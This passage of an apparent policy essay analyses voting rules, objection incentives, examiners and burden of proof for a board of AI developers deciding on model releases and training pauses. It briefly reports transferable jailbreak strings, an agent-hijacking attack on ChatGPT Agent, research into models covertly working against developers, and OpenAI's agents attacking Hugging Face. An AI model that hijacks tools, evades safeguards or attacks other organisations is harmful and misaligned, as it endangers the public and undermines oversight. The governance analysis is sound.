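A few recent studies have tried unanimity rules on groups of AI models. *Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, 2026) offers the most direct comparison. In this study, six AI reviewers assessed six proposals for letting a network of computers agree even if some are faulty or malicious. Three reviewers ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three on GPT-4. Each had its own priority, such as simplicity, efficiency or the quality of the proofs. All six proposals had already met the study's basic requirements.

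| Rule | Proposals accepted, of 6 |
|---|---|
| Any reviewer can veto | 0 |
| Average score of at least 0.6 | 6 |
| Rule designed by the reviewers | 2 |
| The same rule after one revision | 3 |

The reviewers designed their own rule after the veto blocked every proposal. Under this rule, only an objection that identified a concrete, checkable flaw could block a proposal, and the block lasted until the reviewer withdrew the objection or acknowledged a rebuttal. This is closer to a veto with reasons than to a full referral rule, because no outside examiner tested the objection. Five of the six reviewers approved a revision that relaxed some of the rule's numerical limits.

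The study shows that a veto can produce complete deadlock among reviewers with different priorities. This is unsurprising, because six reviewers who each vetoed 30 per cent of proposals at random would reject all six proposals almost half the time. The study cannot show which rule made fewer mistakes, because it had no independent measure of which proposals deserved acceptance. De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz also ran each rule only once, on proposals they had selected to cause disagreement, and had asked the reviewers for a rule that would accept more than the veto did.

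In *Vibe Coding on Trial*, Ullah and Serwadda (2026) asked unanimous juries of one to six models to approve or reject database queries written by AI, and ran the queries on ten test databases to see which were correct. Small juries of strong models reduced the number of wrong queries accepted while still passing many good ones, though the results depended heavily on which models were chosen. Such a jury suits a company that can send rejected queries to a human reviewer, but a developer has no similar second chance after the board vetoes its model.

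## Will members raise the concerns they have?

The error rates above are based on the assumption that a member who thinks a release is dangerous always objects. But a member may not object even under an open veto, which lets any one member stop a release alone. According to voting theory, even an honest member has a reason to approve a release against its own evidence, and competition gives it several more.

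### Why a worried member might approve

Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer described the problem in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998), a model of juries that must be unanimous to convict. Each juror has one piece of evidence, which may be misleading. A juror's vote changes the verdict only if all the others vote to convict, so each juror should assume that they will when deciding how to vote. If the others are voting on their evidence, all of that evidence points to guilt, and together it may outweigh the juror's own. A juror with evidence of innocence may therefore vote to convict.

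The same reasoning applies to Proposal A. Suppose, as before, that one release in ten is dangerous, and that each member's tests raise an alarm about half of the dangerous models and a tenth of the safe ones. If one member's tests raise an alarm, the probability that the model is dangerous is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.09), or 36 per cent. But the member's veto changes the outcome only if the other four approve. If they approve because their own tests raised no alarm, the probability of one alarm and four clear results is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5⁴ with a dangerous model and 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴ with a safe one, so the probability of danger falls to 5 per cent.

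The member should then approve unless releasing a dangerous model is at least 19 times as bad as blocking a safe one. Sah and Stiglitz's condition for requiring unanimity gave the same ratio. So for the worst risks, a worried member should still use its veto. For lesser risks, a board that chooses an open veto also gives its members a reason to ignore their own alarms.

They can't all ignore every alarm, because their approval would then no longer be a sign of reassuring tests. In equilibrium, a worried member vetoes with some probability m, which solves

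[(1 − dm)/(1 − sm)]ⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − π)/π × (s/d) × (C_s/C_d)

If a dangerous release is ten times as bad as a blocked safe one, a worried member of a five-member board uses its veto with probability m = 0.80. A dangerous model then passes with probability 0.08, compared with 0.03 if every worried member used its veto. On a board of ten, m falls to 0.42 and a dangerous model passes with probability 0.10, compared with 0.001 if every worried member used its veto. Doubling the number of companies that test the model makes the board slightly less safe, because each company relies more on the others to veto.

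Real developers could easily rely on one another too much. A rival may approve because it never tested the model, used the same flawed test or wants a favour in return. A member that treats this approval as independent evidence that the model is safe will be too reassured.

For Proposal B, the same reasoning makes an open veto less obstructive. A member whose own tests are reassuring would put the probability that training is dangerous at about 6 per cent. But its veto matters only if the other four all support the pause, and if they do so because of their tests, the probability of danger rises to 97 per cent. An honest member should therefore often let the pause go ahead, although the developer with the most to lose from it may veto it anyway.

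### Talking before the vote

The jurors in this model never speak to one another. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) adds a non-binding straw poll before the vote. If the jurors would all agree on the verdict after seeing all the evidence, they report their own evidence honestly in the poll, and any voting rule then leads to the right decision. But if they are known to have different standards of proof, they will not all report honestly under any voting rule. Five developers that tolerate different amounts of risk are closer to the second case.

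*Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty and Voting Rules* (Austen-Smith and Feddersen, 2005) examines what happens when members are unsure of one another's standards. Its example has three jurors, who could equally be three developers voting on whether to release a model. Each has one piece of evidence, either reassuring or alarming. A cautious developer wants to release the model only if all three pieces are reassuring, while a bold one wants to release it if at least one is. Before the vote, each developer reports its evidence to the others, who cannot verify the report.

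Suppose a release requires unanimity and a bold developer has alarming evidence. Calling the evidence reassuring changes the outcome only if both other members have reassuring evidence and at least one of them is cautious. In that case the bold developer wants the release, so the lie helps it. If the others turn out to have alarming evidence too, it can still veto the release, so the lie can't lead to a release it opposes.

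Under majority rule, the same lie can backfire. If the other two developers are both bold and both have alarming evidence, the false report persuades them to release a model that all three would have rejected, and the liar cannot stop them alone. Let p be the probability that a piece of evidence is correct and q the probability that a developer is cautious. If safe and dangerous models are equally common, a bold developer with alarming evidence tells the truth when

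((1 − q)/q)² ≥ p(1 − p)/(p³ + (1 − p)³)

A symmetric condition applies to cautious developers with reassuring evidence. When evidence is correct 80 per cent of the time, all three developers are honest if q is between about 0.36 and 0.64.

Austen-Smith and Feddersen prove that this weakness of unanimity is general. Members can all be fully honest under unanimity only if it is common knowledge that they would never disagree about what the combined evidence justifies. In that case, they can all be fully honest under any other voting rule too.

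The proof also implies that the kind of dishonesty depends on the default. A member with a veto can safely overstate the case for a change, because it can still block the change later. That means hiding doubts about the model under Proposal A, and exaggerating the danger of training to win over reluctant members under Proposal B. A board with an open veto could therefore hear too little about danger when it considers a release and too much when it considers a pause.

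How far the result applies to AI developers depends on two of its assumptions. Majority rule has an advantage only if members are unsure of one another's standards. Developers can guess a lot about their rivals' commercial interests, though perhaps less about how much risk the rivals' leaders would accept. The result also assumes that members can't verify one another's statements. A company that has to hand over its test results can still leave some out, but it would find it harder to pass off an alarming result as a reassuring one.

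### Does the voting rule still matter after a discussion?

*Deliberative Voting* (Gerardi and Yariv, 2006) proves that if members can talk in any way they like before voting, they can reach the same outcomes under every non-unanimous rule. They can settle the decision during the discussion and then all vote for it, so no member can change the result by voting differently. If adoption requires unanimity, one member can still block it at the vote, so the members can reach only some of these outcomes.

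On the board of five, requiring four votes instead of three would therefore not change what an ideal discussion could achieve, though the members might still settle on a bad outcome. The result is also less convincing if some members favour one option whatever the evidence. Gerardi and Yariv point out that American courts try to remove such people from juries, but a shared safety body can hardly expel a frontier developer for being unwilling ever to support a pause.

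There is also a good argument for requiring more votes. In *Deliberating Collective Decisions*, Chan, Lizzeri and colleagues model a committee that can keep gathering information until enough members vote for one of two options. A higher threshold makes the committee deliberate longer and decide more accurately, while majority rule is more vulnerable to impatient members. Developers in a race are likely to be impatient, so three of them might end a discussion too soon.

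But a member who withholds its vote in this model prolongs the inquiry, whereas a member who uses an open veto ends it. A referral rule, which lets a member insist on more examination, seems closer to what Chan and colleagues find valuable.

### What people do in experiments

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested the jury model with coloured balls. Groups of three or six had to decide which of two jars the experimenters had chosen. Each member privately saw one ball, which had a 70 per cent chance of matching the jar's colour. Some groups needed a majority to choose the jar that stood for guilt, and others needed unanimity. Some groups held a straw poll first.

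Theory predicts that, under unanimity and without a poll, 31 per cent of members who see a ball indicating innocence will vote for guilt in groups of three, and 65 per cent in groups of six. The observed figures were about 36 and 48 per cent. So people do vote against their own evidence under unanimity, but in the larger groups they do so less often than predicted.

A group of six would convict an innocent defendant about 19 per cent of the time at the predicted rate, but only about 7 per cent at the observed rate. In the experiment, unanimity led to fewer wrong convictions than majority rule, contrary to Feddersen and Pesendorfer's prediction. People revealed much of their evidence in the straw polls, though Gerardi and Yariv note that they revealed less than Coughlan's theory implies.

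Jacob Goeree and Leeat Yariv allowed much freer discussion in *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation* (2011). They had groups of nine decide by simple majority, two-thirds majority or unanimity, and varied how far the members' interests conflicted. The rules led to clearly different outcomes when members could not communicate. When members could chat, they mostly shared their evidence honestly and made better decisions, and the choice of rule made much less difference.

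This is the best evidence against worrying too much about the voting rule. It is not very strong evidence about AI developers, because a student who reports the colour of a ball reveals no trade secrets and doesn't have to worry about what the others will do next year.

People seem to vote strategically even when they know less about the odds. Li and Suzuki (2015), in *Jury Voting without Objective Probability*, found strategic voting among subjects who were not told how reliable the evidence was, which is closer to the situation of a board judging a new test. The order of voting may also matter. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* reports that people behaved quite differently when they voted one after another instead of all at once, although in theory the same strategies should work either way. If the board of five votes aloud, the developer that speaks first could influence the rest.

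### Voting no without a veto

Under strict unanimity, a member with mild doubts has to either approve a proposal or block it. *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2018) would give that member a third option. Members can vote yes, vote no or veto, and a proposal passes if it gets enough yes votes and nobody vetoes it. The UN Security Council works roughly like this, although only its five permanent members have vetoes.

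In one of Bouton and colleagues' examples, three members who want the same thing vote on a reform that is equally likely to be good or bad, and each has evidence that is right two-thirds of the time. Under unanimity, a member whose evidence is against the reform is reluctant to block it, for the reason Feddersen and Pesendorfer give, but sometimes does. The group makes the better choice about 65 per cent of the time. If members can vote no without vetoing the reform, they vote on their evidence and the majority is right 74 per cent of the time, which is the best any rule could do with three such pieces of evidence.

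A member should use its veto only if its own bad news would outweigh good news from everyone else. On the board of five, an alarm is five times as likely for a dangerous model as for a safe one, and a reassuring test is 1.8 times as likely for a safe model as for a dangerous one. Four reassuring tests are therefore 1.8⁴, or about 10.5, times as likely for a safe model. Dangerous models are nine times rarer than safe ones, but if releasing one is nine times as bad as blocking a safe one, these factors cancel and only the tests matter. Since five is less than 10.5, a member whose test raises an alarm should vote no without vetoing. A member that got working instructions for a weapon out of the model should veto, because that evidence would outweigh four reassuring tests.

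Bouton and colleagues prove that when members with shared aims weigh the two kinds of mistake in the same way, nobody does worse under simple majority with vetoes than under unanimity, and usually everyone does better. Members who always oppose the reform lose nothing, because they keep their veto. However, in a second equilibrium, nobody uses the ordinary no vote and the group does no better than under unanimity. The same three economists tested the rule in *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory* (2017), and groups using majority with vetoes outperformed groups using unanimity.

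The rule is easy to adopt and should help honest members who are unsure. It does not stop a rival that would veto the model in Proposal A whatever the evidence, because such a member blocks the release under either rule.

### What an objection costs a developer

In all of these models, speaking up has no downside, but for a company it usually does, and much less is known about how that affects behaviour. No published study seems to have measured how often AI developers keep quiet about dangers in a rival's model, so what follows is mostly inferred from their incentives.

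An objection can reveal trade secrets. A rival that thinks the model in Proposal A can help with biological weapons may have to explain why by describing a test it spent months developing. If it knows about the danger because one of its own unreleased models has the same ability, objecting shows the other members how far it has got.

The objector also risks retaliation. The developer in Proposal A could vote against the objector's next model, and it could retaliate commercially if it is also the objector's customer, supplier or investor. This risk may keep the members with the most experience of frontier models from objecting, since they are likely to have the most releases coming up.

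The danger may also exist in the objector's own models. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues found strings of text that broke the safeguards of small open models. Many of these strings also worked on larger commercial models that had not been used in the search. A company that reports such a weakness in a rival's model should expect somebody to try it on the company's own models. Under Alaga and Schuett's pausing scheme, a confirmed danger would stop similar work everywhere, including at the company that found it.

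The drawbacks of objecting deter companies more when several know about the same danger, because each can hope that another will object. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose k companies have seen the danger, each gains b if at least one objects, and any company that objects loses c. In the symmetric equilibrium, nobody objects with probability (c/b)^(k/(k − 1)). If c is 30 per cent of b, a company that knows it is the only witness always objects. With two witnesses, there is a 9 per cent chance that nobody objects, and with five, the chance is 22 per cent.

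If the burden of speaking up falls from 30 to 10 per cent of the benefit, the chance that five witnesses all stay silent falls from 22 to 6 per cent.

### Named, confidential and staff objections

If the board knows who objected, it can question that company and consider its motives. The objector also has to defend its claim, which should discourage careless objections. But a named objector faces all the drawbacks described above.

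When an objection is confidential, only the examiner knows which company made it. This makes retaliation harder, and it lets the company show the examiner a test that it would never show its rivals. On a board of five, though, the developer in Proposal A knows that the objection came from one of four companies. If just one of them has a large biology team, an objection about biological weapons almost certainly came from that company. The votes can also reveal who objected, so confidentiality would work much better with a secret ballot. Confidentiality also makes it harder for the other members to recognise an objection made in bad faith.

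US aviation uses confidentiality to learn about mistakes that people would rather hide. Since 1976, NASA has collected safety reports from pilots and others and removed their names before sharing the information. The aviation regulator generally does not penalise a person for an unintentional violation if they report it promptly. A shared safety body could make a similar promise to companies. If a developer reported a weakness in a rival's model and admitted that its own model had the same one, the board could give it a fixed period to repair its model before taking any action against it. This would remove one reason to keep quiet, though it would not protect the developer's trade secrets.

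Staff objections address a different problem, which is that the people who know most about the model in Proposal A work for the company that wants to release it, and that company will not object to its own proposal. If only members can object, these employees can reach the board only by persuading a rival to object, and they could lose their jobs for doing so. In 2024, a group of current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies for an anonymous way to raise concerns with company boards, regulators and an independent organisation.

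A body could let employees write directly to the examiner, who would decide whether to treat the message as an objection. Employees who write would need protection against being fired, and those on small teams may still be easy to identify. Some will have seen only part of the evidence, but a mistaken message would take up only a few hours if the examiner can reject it quickly, which is far less harmful than a mistaken veto that can keep a model off the market indefinitely. For permission proposals, letting staff raise concerns seems at least as valuable as letting rivals object, because it reaches people who have worked with the model for months.

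### Fire alarms and police patrols

Matthew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished two kinds of oversight in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984). In "police patrol" oversight, Congress inspects a sample of what government agencies do, looking for violations. In "fire alarm" oversight, it sets up procedures that let citizens and interest groups complain, and investigates when they do. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress seemed to neglect oversight only because scholars were looking for patrols, and that legislators prefer alarms because they take less time and direct them to problems that voters care about.

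An open veto and a referral rule both rely on members to raise an alarm. An examiner that tests every release, whether or not anyone objects, works like a patrol. Alarms work well for Congress when the people an agency has harmed know about it and want it to stop. They are less reliable on an AI board, because the members who can raise them are companies, while the people who would suffer most from a biological weapon are members of the public who know nothing about the model.

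The two kinds of oversight can support each other. On the earlier numbers, somebody objects to 47 per cent of releases. If the examiner tested only these, every examination would reveal an objection. If it also tested a random half of the rest, about 36 per cent of examinations would not stem from an objection, so the developer could not be sure that a rival had complained. The examiner would also find some of the dangerous models that nobody had questioned. It would have more work, however, because it would test about 74 per cent of all releases.

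### What a referral adds and takes away

A referral rule should make honest members more willing to object, because a mistaken objection does less damage. Under an open veto, the worried member in Proposal A had a reason to stay silent unless a dangerous release was at least 19 times as bad as blocking a safe one. Under a referral rule, its objection also matters most when nobody else objects, so it should still treat the others' silence as evidence that the model is safe. But the objection now sends the model to an examiner who is right 90 per cent of the time and so will probably clear a safe model. If the examination itself did no harm, the member should object when a dangerous release is more than about twice as bad as blocking a safe one. If an examination harms the developer 31 per cent as much as a block, as in the earlier example of a 57-day delay, the threshold rises to about eight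 times.

Asking for a test of a rival's product would probably also strain relations less than stopping the product, because the request is less hostile and the objector can say that it would be glad to be wrong. This is plausible, but nobody has tested the idea on competing companies.

The table shows how much willingness to object matters. It uses the error rates from the earlier comparison but assumes that only some of the members that judge a release dangerous object to it.

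| Share of worried members that object | Open veto: safe / dangerous release passes | Referral: safe / dangerous release passes |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.59 / 0.03 | 0.96 / 0.13 |
| 80 per cent | 0.66 / 0.08 | 0.97 / 0.17 |
| Half | 0.77 / 0.24 | 0.98 / 0.31 |

If members are equally willing to object under either rule, the veto stops more of the dangerous models. But if half of the worried members object under a veto and 80 per cent object under a referral rule, the veto lets through 24 per cent of dangerous models and the referral rule 17 per cent. The referral rule makes fewer mistakes of both kinds once about 63 per cent of worried members are willing to use it.

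However, a referral rule requires the objector to produce something an examiner can check. Under the model clause, the objector has to describe the danger and suggest a test. An experienced engineer may be right to distrust a model without being able to say why, and an open veto lets the company act on that judgement. Suppose a referral rule makes 90 per cent of worried members willing to object, but three in ten of those willing members have nothing an examiner could test. Only 63 per cent of worried members can then object successfully, so the referral rule loses its advantage over the veto.

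The requirement also brings back some of the burden that a referral rule is supposed to reduce, because the most convincing evidence is often the most commercially sensitive. A board can limit this by letting the objector give its evidence to the examiner alone, and by accepting a suggested line of inquiry when the objector has no finished test. Both measures work only if the objector trusts the examiner with its secrets.

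## Who should examine a disputed proposal, and what must they find?

The objector must trust the examiner with its evidence, and the developer must trust the examiner with its model. The examiner also needs the skill and access to test the claim, and must give an answer in time for the vote. No existing candidate does well on all of these. The board of five would probably do best to combine two candidates, with outside evaluators who already work inside each company gathering the facts and a small standing panel judging them.

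### The candidates

Safety researchers from the other member companies would be the quickest choice, because they know frontier models better than almost anyone. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's public models and published the results. This arrangement may be hard to sustain. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026), an article on an investment news site, reports that a later deal reached the contract stage and then collapsed. On a board of five, the other four members are also all rivals of the developer in Proposal A, so none of them is neutral.

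Government institutes don't compete with developers, and they have shown skill in testing AI products. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's work with CAISI, the US institute, and its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute. CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. Its staff first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but then built an attack that combined them with a trick for hijacking the agent, and it worked about half the time.

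These institutes are vulnerable because they depend on politicians for their independence and on developers for access to models. CAISI signed agreements in May 2026 to test models before and after release (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). Its director at the time, Chris Fall, had just replaced a former Anthropic employee who was reportedly pushed out after four days. The government's framework for testing models up to 30 days before release is voluntary (Goryachev, *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, 2026). If a Chinese developer joined the board, it would probably not accept an American agency as the judge of its models.

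Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a developer for weeks or months, with some of the access employees have. The best known come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley. METR relies on donations and takes no payment for evaluations, although developers give it access and free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

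A small independent panel of scientists could be the most neutral examiner, but it would have no laboratory and no access to anyone's systems, so it would depend on tests that others had run.

| Examiner | Independence | Skill | Access | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members' own experts | Poor, since they work for rivals | Very high | Only what the rival permits | Days or weeks |
| Embedded evaluators | Fair, but the developer chooses them | High, though the teams are small | The deepest of any outsider | Fast if already inside, otherwise months |
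| Government institutes | Good towards developers, weaker towards politicians | High, especially on security | Voluntary | About a month before release |
| Independent panel | Potentially the best | Depends on its members | None of its own | Slow, unless it already exists |

Access is probably the easiest of these to underestimate. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that outside evaluators often get limited use of a model, limited information about it and little time, which can make their results less reliable. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. Before the first dispute, a shared body should write down what its examiner may see, because a developer whose model is under suspicion will want to define "appropriate" narrowly.

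### What Anthropic and OpenAI have promised and done

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators with employee-like access. He wants them to report incidents, check that the company keeps its safety commitments, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. The precedent is banking supervisors, who sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Sam Altman promised the same level of access at OpenAI.

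The companies and the evaluators then argued about who would control the reports. As late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict editorial control, according to sources in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

Ten days later Anthropic announced its terms. Six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can say publicly if it thinks a redaction was unjustified.

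Only METR has these terms. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists four conditions that Anthropic thinks an outside evaluator of frontier models should meet: expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, need the company's approval to publish, so they do not meet the condition on freedom to publish. This matters for Proposal A because SecureBio has the most relevant expertise of any evaluator.

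OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* sets out their tasks:

- Apollo Research will study whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards).
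- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse models while they train, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Apollo has published the most detail about its terms, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Six people will work at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential evidence but not a finding it merely dislikes. They can publish what an employee tells them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, they can say so.

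This falls short of what Altman promised. The evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal messages, and only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees, according to a researcher in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI responds that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

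By early December both companies had let evaluators in or agreed to, but neither programme seems to have produced a public report. Amodei now wants Congress to require embedded evaluators. METR's widely reported finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before came from a separate project, but it shows what a disputing board might face. METR worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, and Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Readers have to take METR's judgement on trust. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. The same concern could arise on a board of five, where those other developers vote.

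The standing panel could get around this by reading the full report in confidence and telling the members whether the redacted evidence supports the conclusion.

The work at Anthropic took 11 weeks, but the model clause allows at most 45 days. Faster examinations have had problems too. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, two METR employees and a third researcher investigated, spending six days on site. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than a human researcher's. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) concludes that the study was incomplete. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) The best reason for a shared body to rely on evaluators who are already inside when a dispute begins is that they could skip the weeks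 of negotiating access and learning the systems.

Protecting trade secrets and keeping unreleased models secure remain obstacles. To protect trade secrets, the companies and evaluators have discussed barring people embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. That would complicate Proposal B, which requires someone to compare training at all five companies. Security is also a concern because in 2026 attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models and later probed its systems, according to METR's list of updates. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but a developer would ask about the attacks before deciding whether to hand over its unreleased model.

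### Who chooses the examiner, and who pays?

If the developer in Proposal A hires its own examiner, the examiner has a reason to please it. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* finds this flaw in several American plans for licensed private auditors, under which developers would typically select and pay the auditors that certify them. These plans include the FRONTIER Act, which was introduced in the House of Representatives in July, and a pilot scheme that Connecticut has already enacted. LawAI would rather make developers buy liability insurance, so that whoever assesses the risk loses money by getting it wrong. This could work for ordinary accidents, but it would help less with a catastrophe that bankrupted the insurer too.

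There is good experimental evidence that how auditors are hired affects how accurately they report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment run with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit, whatever the true figure. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some readings checked again. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

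Five AI developers could copy most of this. They could pay into a common fund a year ahead and let the panel pick the evaluators for each dispute. Choosing them by lot would be harder, because perhaps only a handful of organisations can test a frontier model properly. Rechecking a sample of the results seems feasible and would help the members learn how accurate their examiners are.

### The panel that Microsoft and OpenAI abolished

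The AI industry has already set up one independent panel to settle a question between two companies. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology used to depend on whether OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defined as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Only OpenAI could decide that it had, and Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early (Fortune, 2025).

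In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. OpenAI said at the time that the revenue-sharing arrangement would last until the panel verified AGI, so a lot of money depended on the panel's decision. TechRadar called the panel one of the most important changes in the contract.

The panel no longer has a role, because the companies removed the AGI clause when they rewrote their agreement on 27 April 2026, six months after creating the panel. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) says that no independent panel remains to declare AGI. Payments now continue until 2030, up to a cap, and Microsoft describes them as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". In The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026), a person familiar with Microsoft's position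 said the company had given up exclusivity in return for certainty.

The panel apparently never had a claim to judge, so nobody knows whether it would have worked. But Microsoft, with billions at stake, chose to pay for a fixed date rather than leave the matter to experts applying a very vague definition. Developers on a shared body might feel the same about a panel that had to decide whether a model was "safe". They would find it easier to accept a narrow question, such as whether the model gives a non-expert working instructions for a particular kind of weapon.

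The panel also had no power to start an inquiry. If OpenAI had built AGI and not announced it, the experts would have had nothing to verify. And two companies could abolish the panel as soon as both found it inconvenient. A board of five should at least prevent its members from dissolving the panel or replacing its experts during a dispute.

### Should the board be able to rewrite the examiner's advice?

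An examiner will rarely share the board's exact priorities. People who choose to work on AI safety are probably more cautious than the average developer, so a board may want to keep the power to change whatever they recommend. Thomas Gilligan and Keith Krehbiel showed why keeping that power can backfire in *Collective Decisionmaking and Standing Committees* (1987). They argued that the US House of Representatives often votes on a committee's bill under a rule that forbids amendments because finding out what a policy would do takes work. The committee will work harder, and reveal more of what it learns, if the full House cannot use the findings to write a different bill.

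To take an example with invented numbers, suppose the five developers have agreed to pause for five months unless they choose another length. The best length for the board depends on facts that only an examiner can discover, and it is equally likely to be anything from zero to ten months. The examiner always wants one month more than the board. Each side's loss is the square of the gap, in months, between the actual pause and the one it wants.

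If the board can amend the recommendation, it will expect the examiner to exaggerate. The examiner can then credibly report only whether the board's best length is above or below three months, and the board responds with a pause of 6.5 or 1.5 months. If the board can only accept the recommendation or keep the five-month pause, the examiner usually recommends exactly one month more than the board's best length. The board accepts because this is still better than five months. (The examiner does distort its recommendation when the best length is between six and eight months, and the board keeps the five-month pause when it is between four and six.)

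| Rule | Board's average loss | Value of the examination to the examiner |
|---|---|---|
| No examination | 8.3 | None |
| Board can amend | 3.1 | 5.3 |
| Board can only accept or reject | 1.5 | 8.8 |

If a thorough examination takes time and effort equivalent to 7 units, the examiner will do it only under the last rule. Under that rule, however, the pause is on average a month longer than the board wants. The board's loss from this bias grows quickly as the two sides' aims diverge. If the examiner would do the work anyway, the board does better to keep its power to amend once the examiner wants a pause about 1.6 months longer than the board does.

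How much this matters for AI depends on why examiners work hard. A House committee is rewarded mainly with influence over policy, whereas a shared body can pay its examiner and inspect the work. *Asymmetric Information and Legislative Rules* (Vijay Krishna and John Morgan, 2001) also offers a way to avoid the trade-off. In its model, two committees that lean in opposite directions can together reveal everything they know, even if the parent body may amend freely. A board could try this with one cautious evaluator and one who worries more about needless delay, if the developer would give both access.

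For most disputes, a reasonable compromise would be to require four out of five board votes to amend the examiner's recommended conditions. The examiner's work would then usually influence the outcome, but an examiner with extreme views could not impose them.

### Must the proposer show safety, or the objector show danger?

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is weak. In that situation, the model in Proposal A is released if the objector has to show that it is dangerous, but not if the developer has to show that it is safe.

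People often think of proof as meaning "more likely than not", but that is the right standard only if the two possible mistakes are equally bad. Using C_d for the cost of releasing a dangerous model and C_s for the cost of blocking a safe one, as before, the board should refuse a release when the probability of danger is above

C_s/(C_s + C_d)

If allowing a dangerous release is 20 times as bad as blocking a safe one, the board should refuse when the chance of disaster exceeds 1/21, or just under 5 per cent. An objector who shows a 10 per cent chance of disaster has given the board ample reason to refuse, even without showing that disaster is likely.

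This suggests putting the burden of proof on the developer. But nobody can prove that a model is completely safe, and testers can only put limits on how often it fails. If a model passes n independent tests without failing, testers can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. So 300 clean tests support a claim of less than one failure in 100, and a claim of less than one in a million takes 3 million tests. Even these figures are optimistic, because attackers look for weak points instead of asking at random. If a board demanded proof of safety without specifying how much, any objector could veto a proposal by saying the evidence was insufficient.

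Alternatively, the developer could set out its argument that the model is safe, and the examiner could look for flaws in it. METR already works this way. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with AI speeding up AI research, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR only had to show that Anthropic's reasons for confidence were poor. This takes much less time than showing that a model is dangerous, and it tells the developer what to fix.

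Proposal B needs different treatment. A sensible approach is to split the burden of proof between supporters of the pause and the companies that want to keep training. Supporters would first have to describe a specific and credible way in which continued training could cause serious harm. The companies would then have to explain why that harm won't happen, or how they would notice it in time. If the burden always fell on whoever proposes a change, supporters would have to prove danger while the companies had to prove nothing. Always placing it on whoever wants to run the risk would require every developer to prove that its next model will be safe before anyone has built it, which would probably stop frontier training.

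### How EU medicines law splits the burden

EU medicines regulators have split the burden of proof for years. Under Directive 2001/83/EC, a company that wants to sell a medicine in several countries can have one country assess it, and the others are expected to accept the assessment. The company has to show that the medicine works and that its benefits outweigh its risks.

Another country has 90 days to approve the assessment. It can refuse only on the grounds of a "potential serious risk to public health", and Article 29 requires it to explain its reasons in detail to the other countries and the company. The European Commission's guideline defines such a risk as a significant probability that a serious hazard from the medicine, in its proposed use, will affect public health. A hazard is serious if, for example, it could cause death, a stay in hospital or lasting disability. A country cannot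 object just because it prefers different national rules.

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| A group of national regulators tries to reach agreement, after hearing the company | 60 days |
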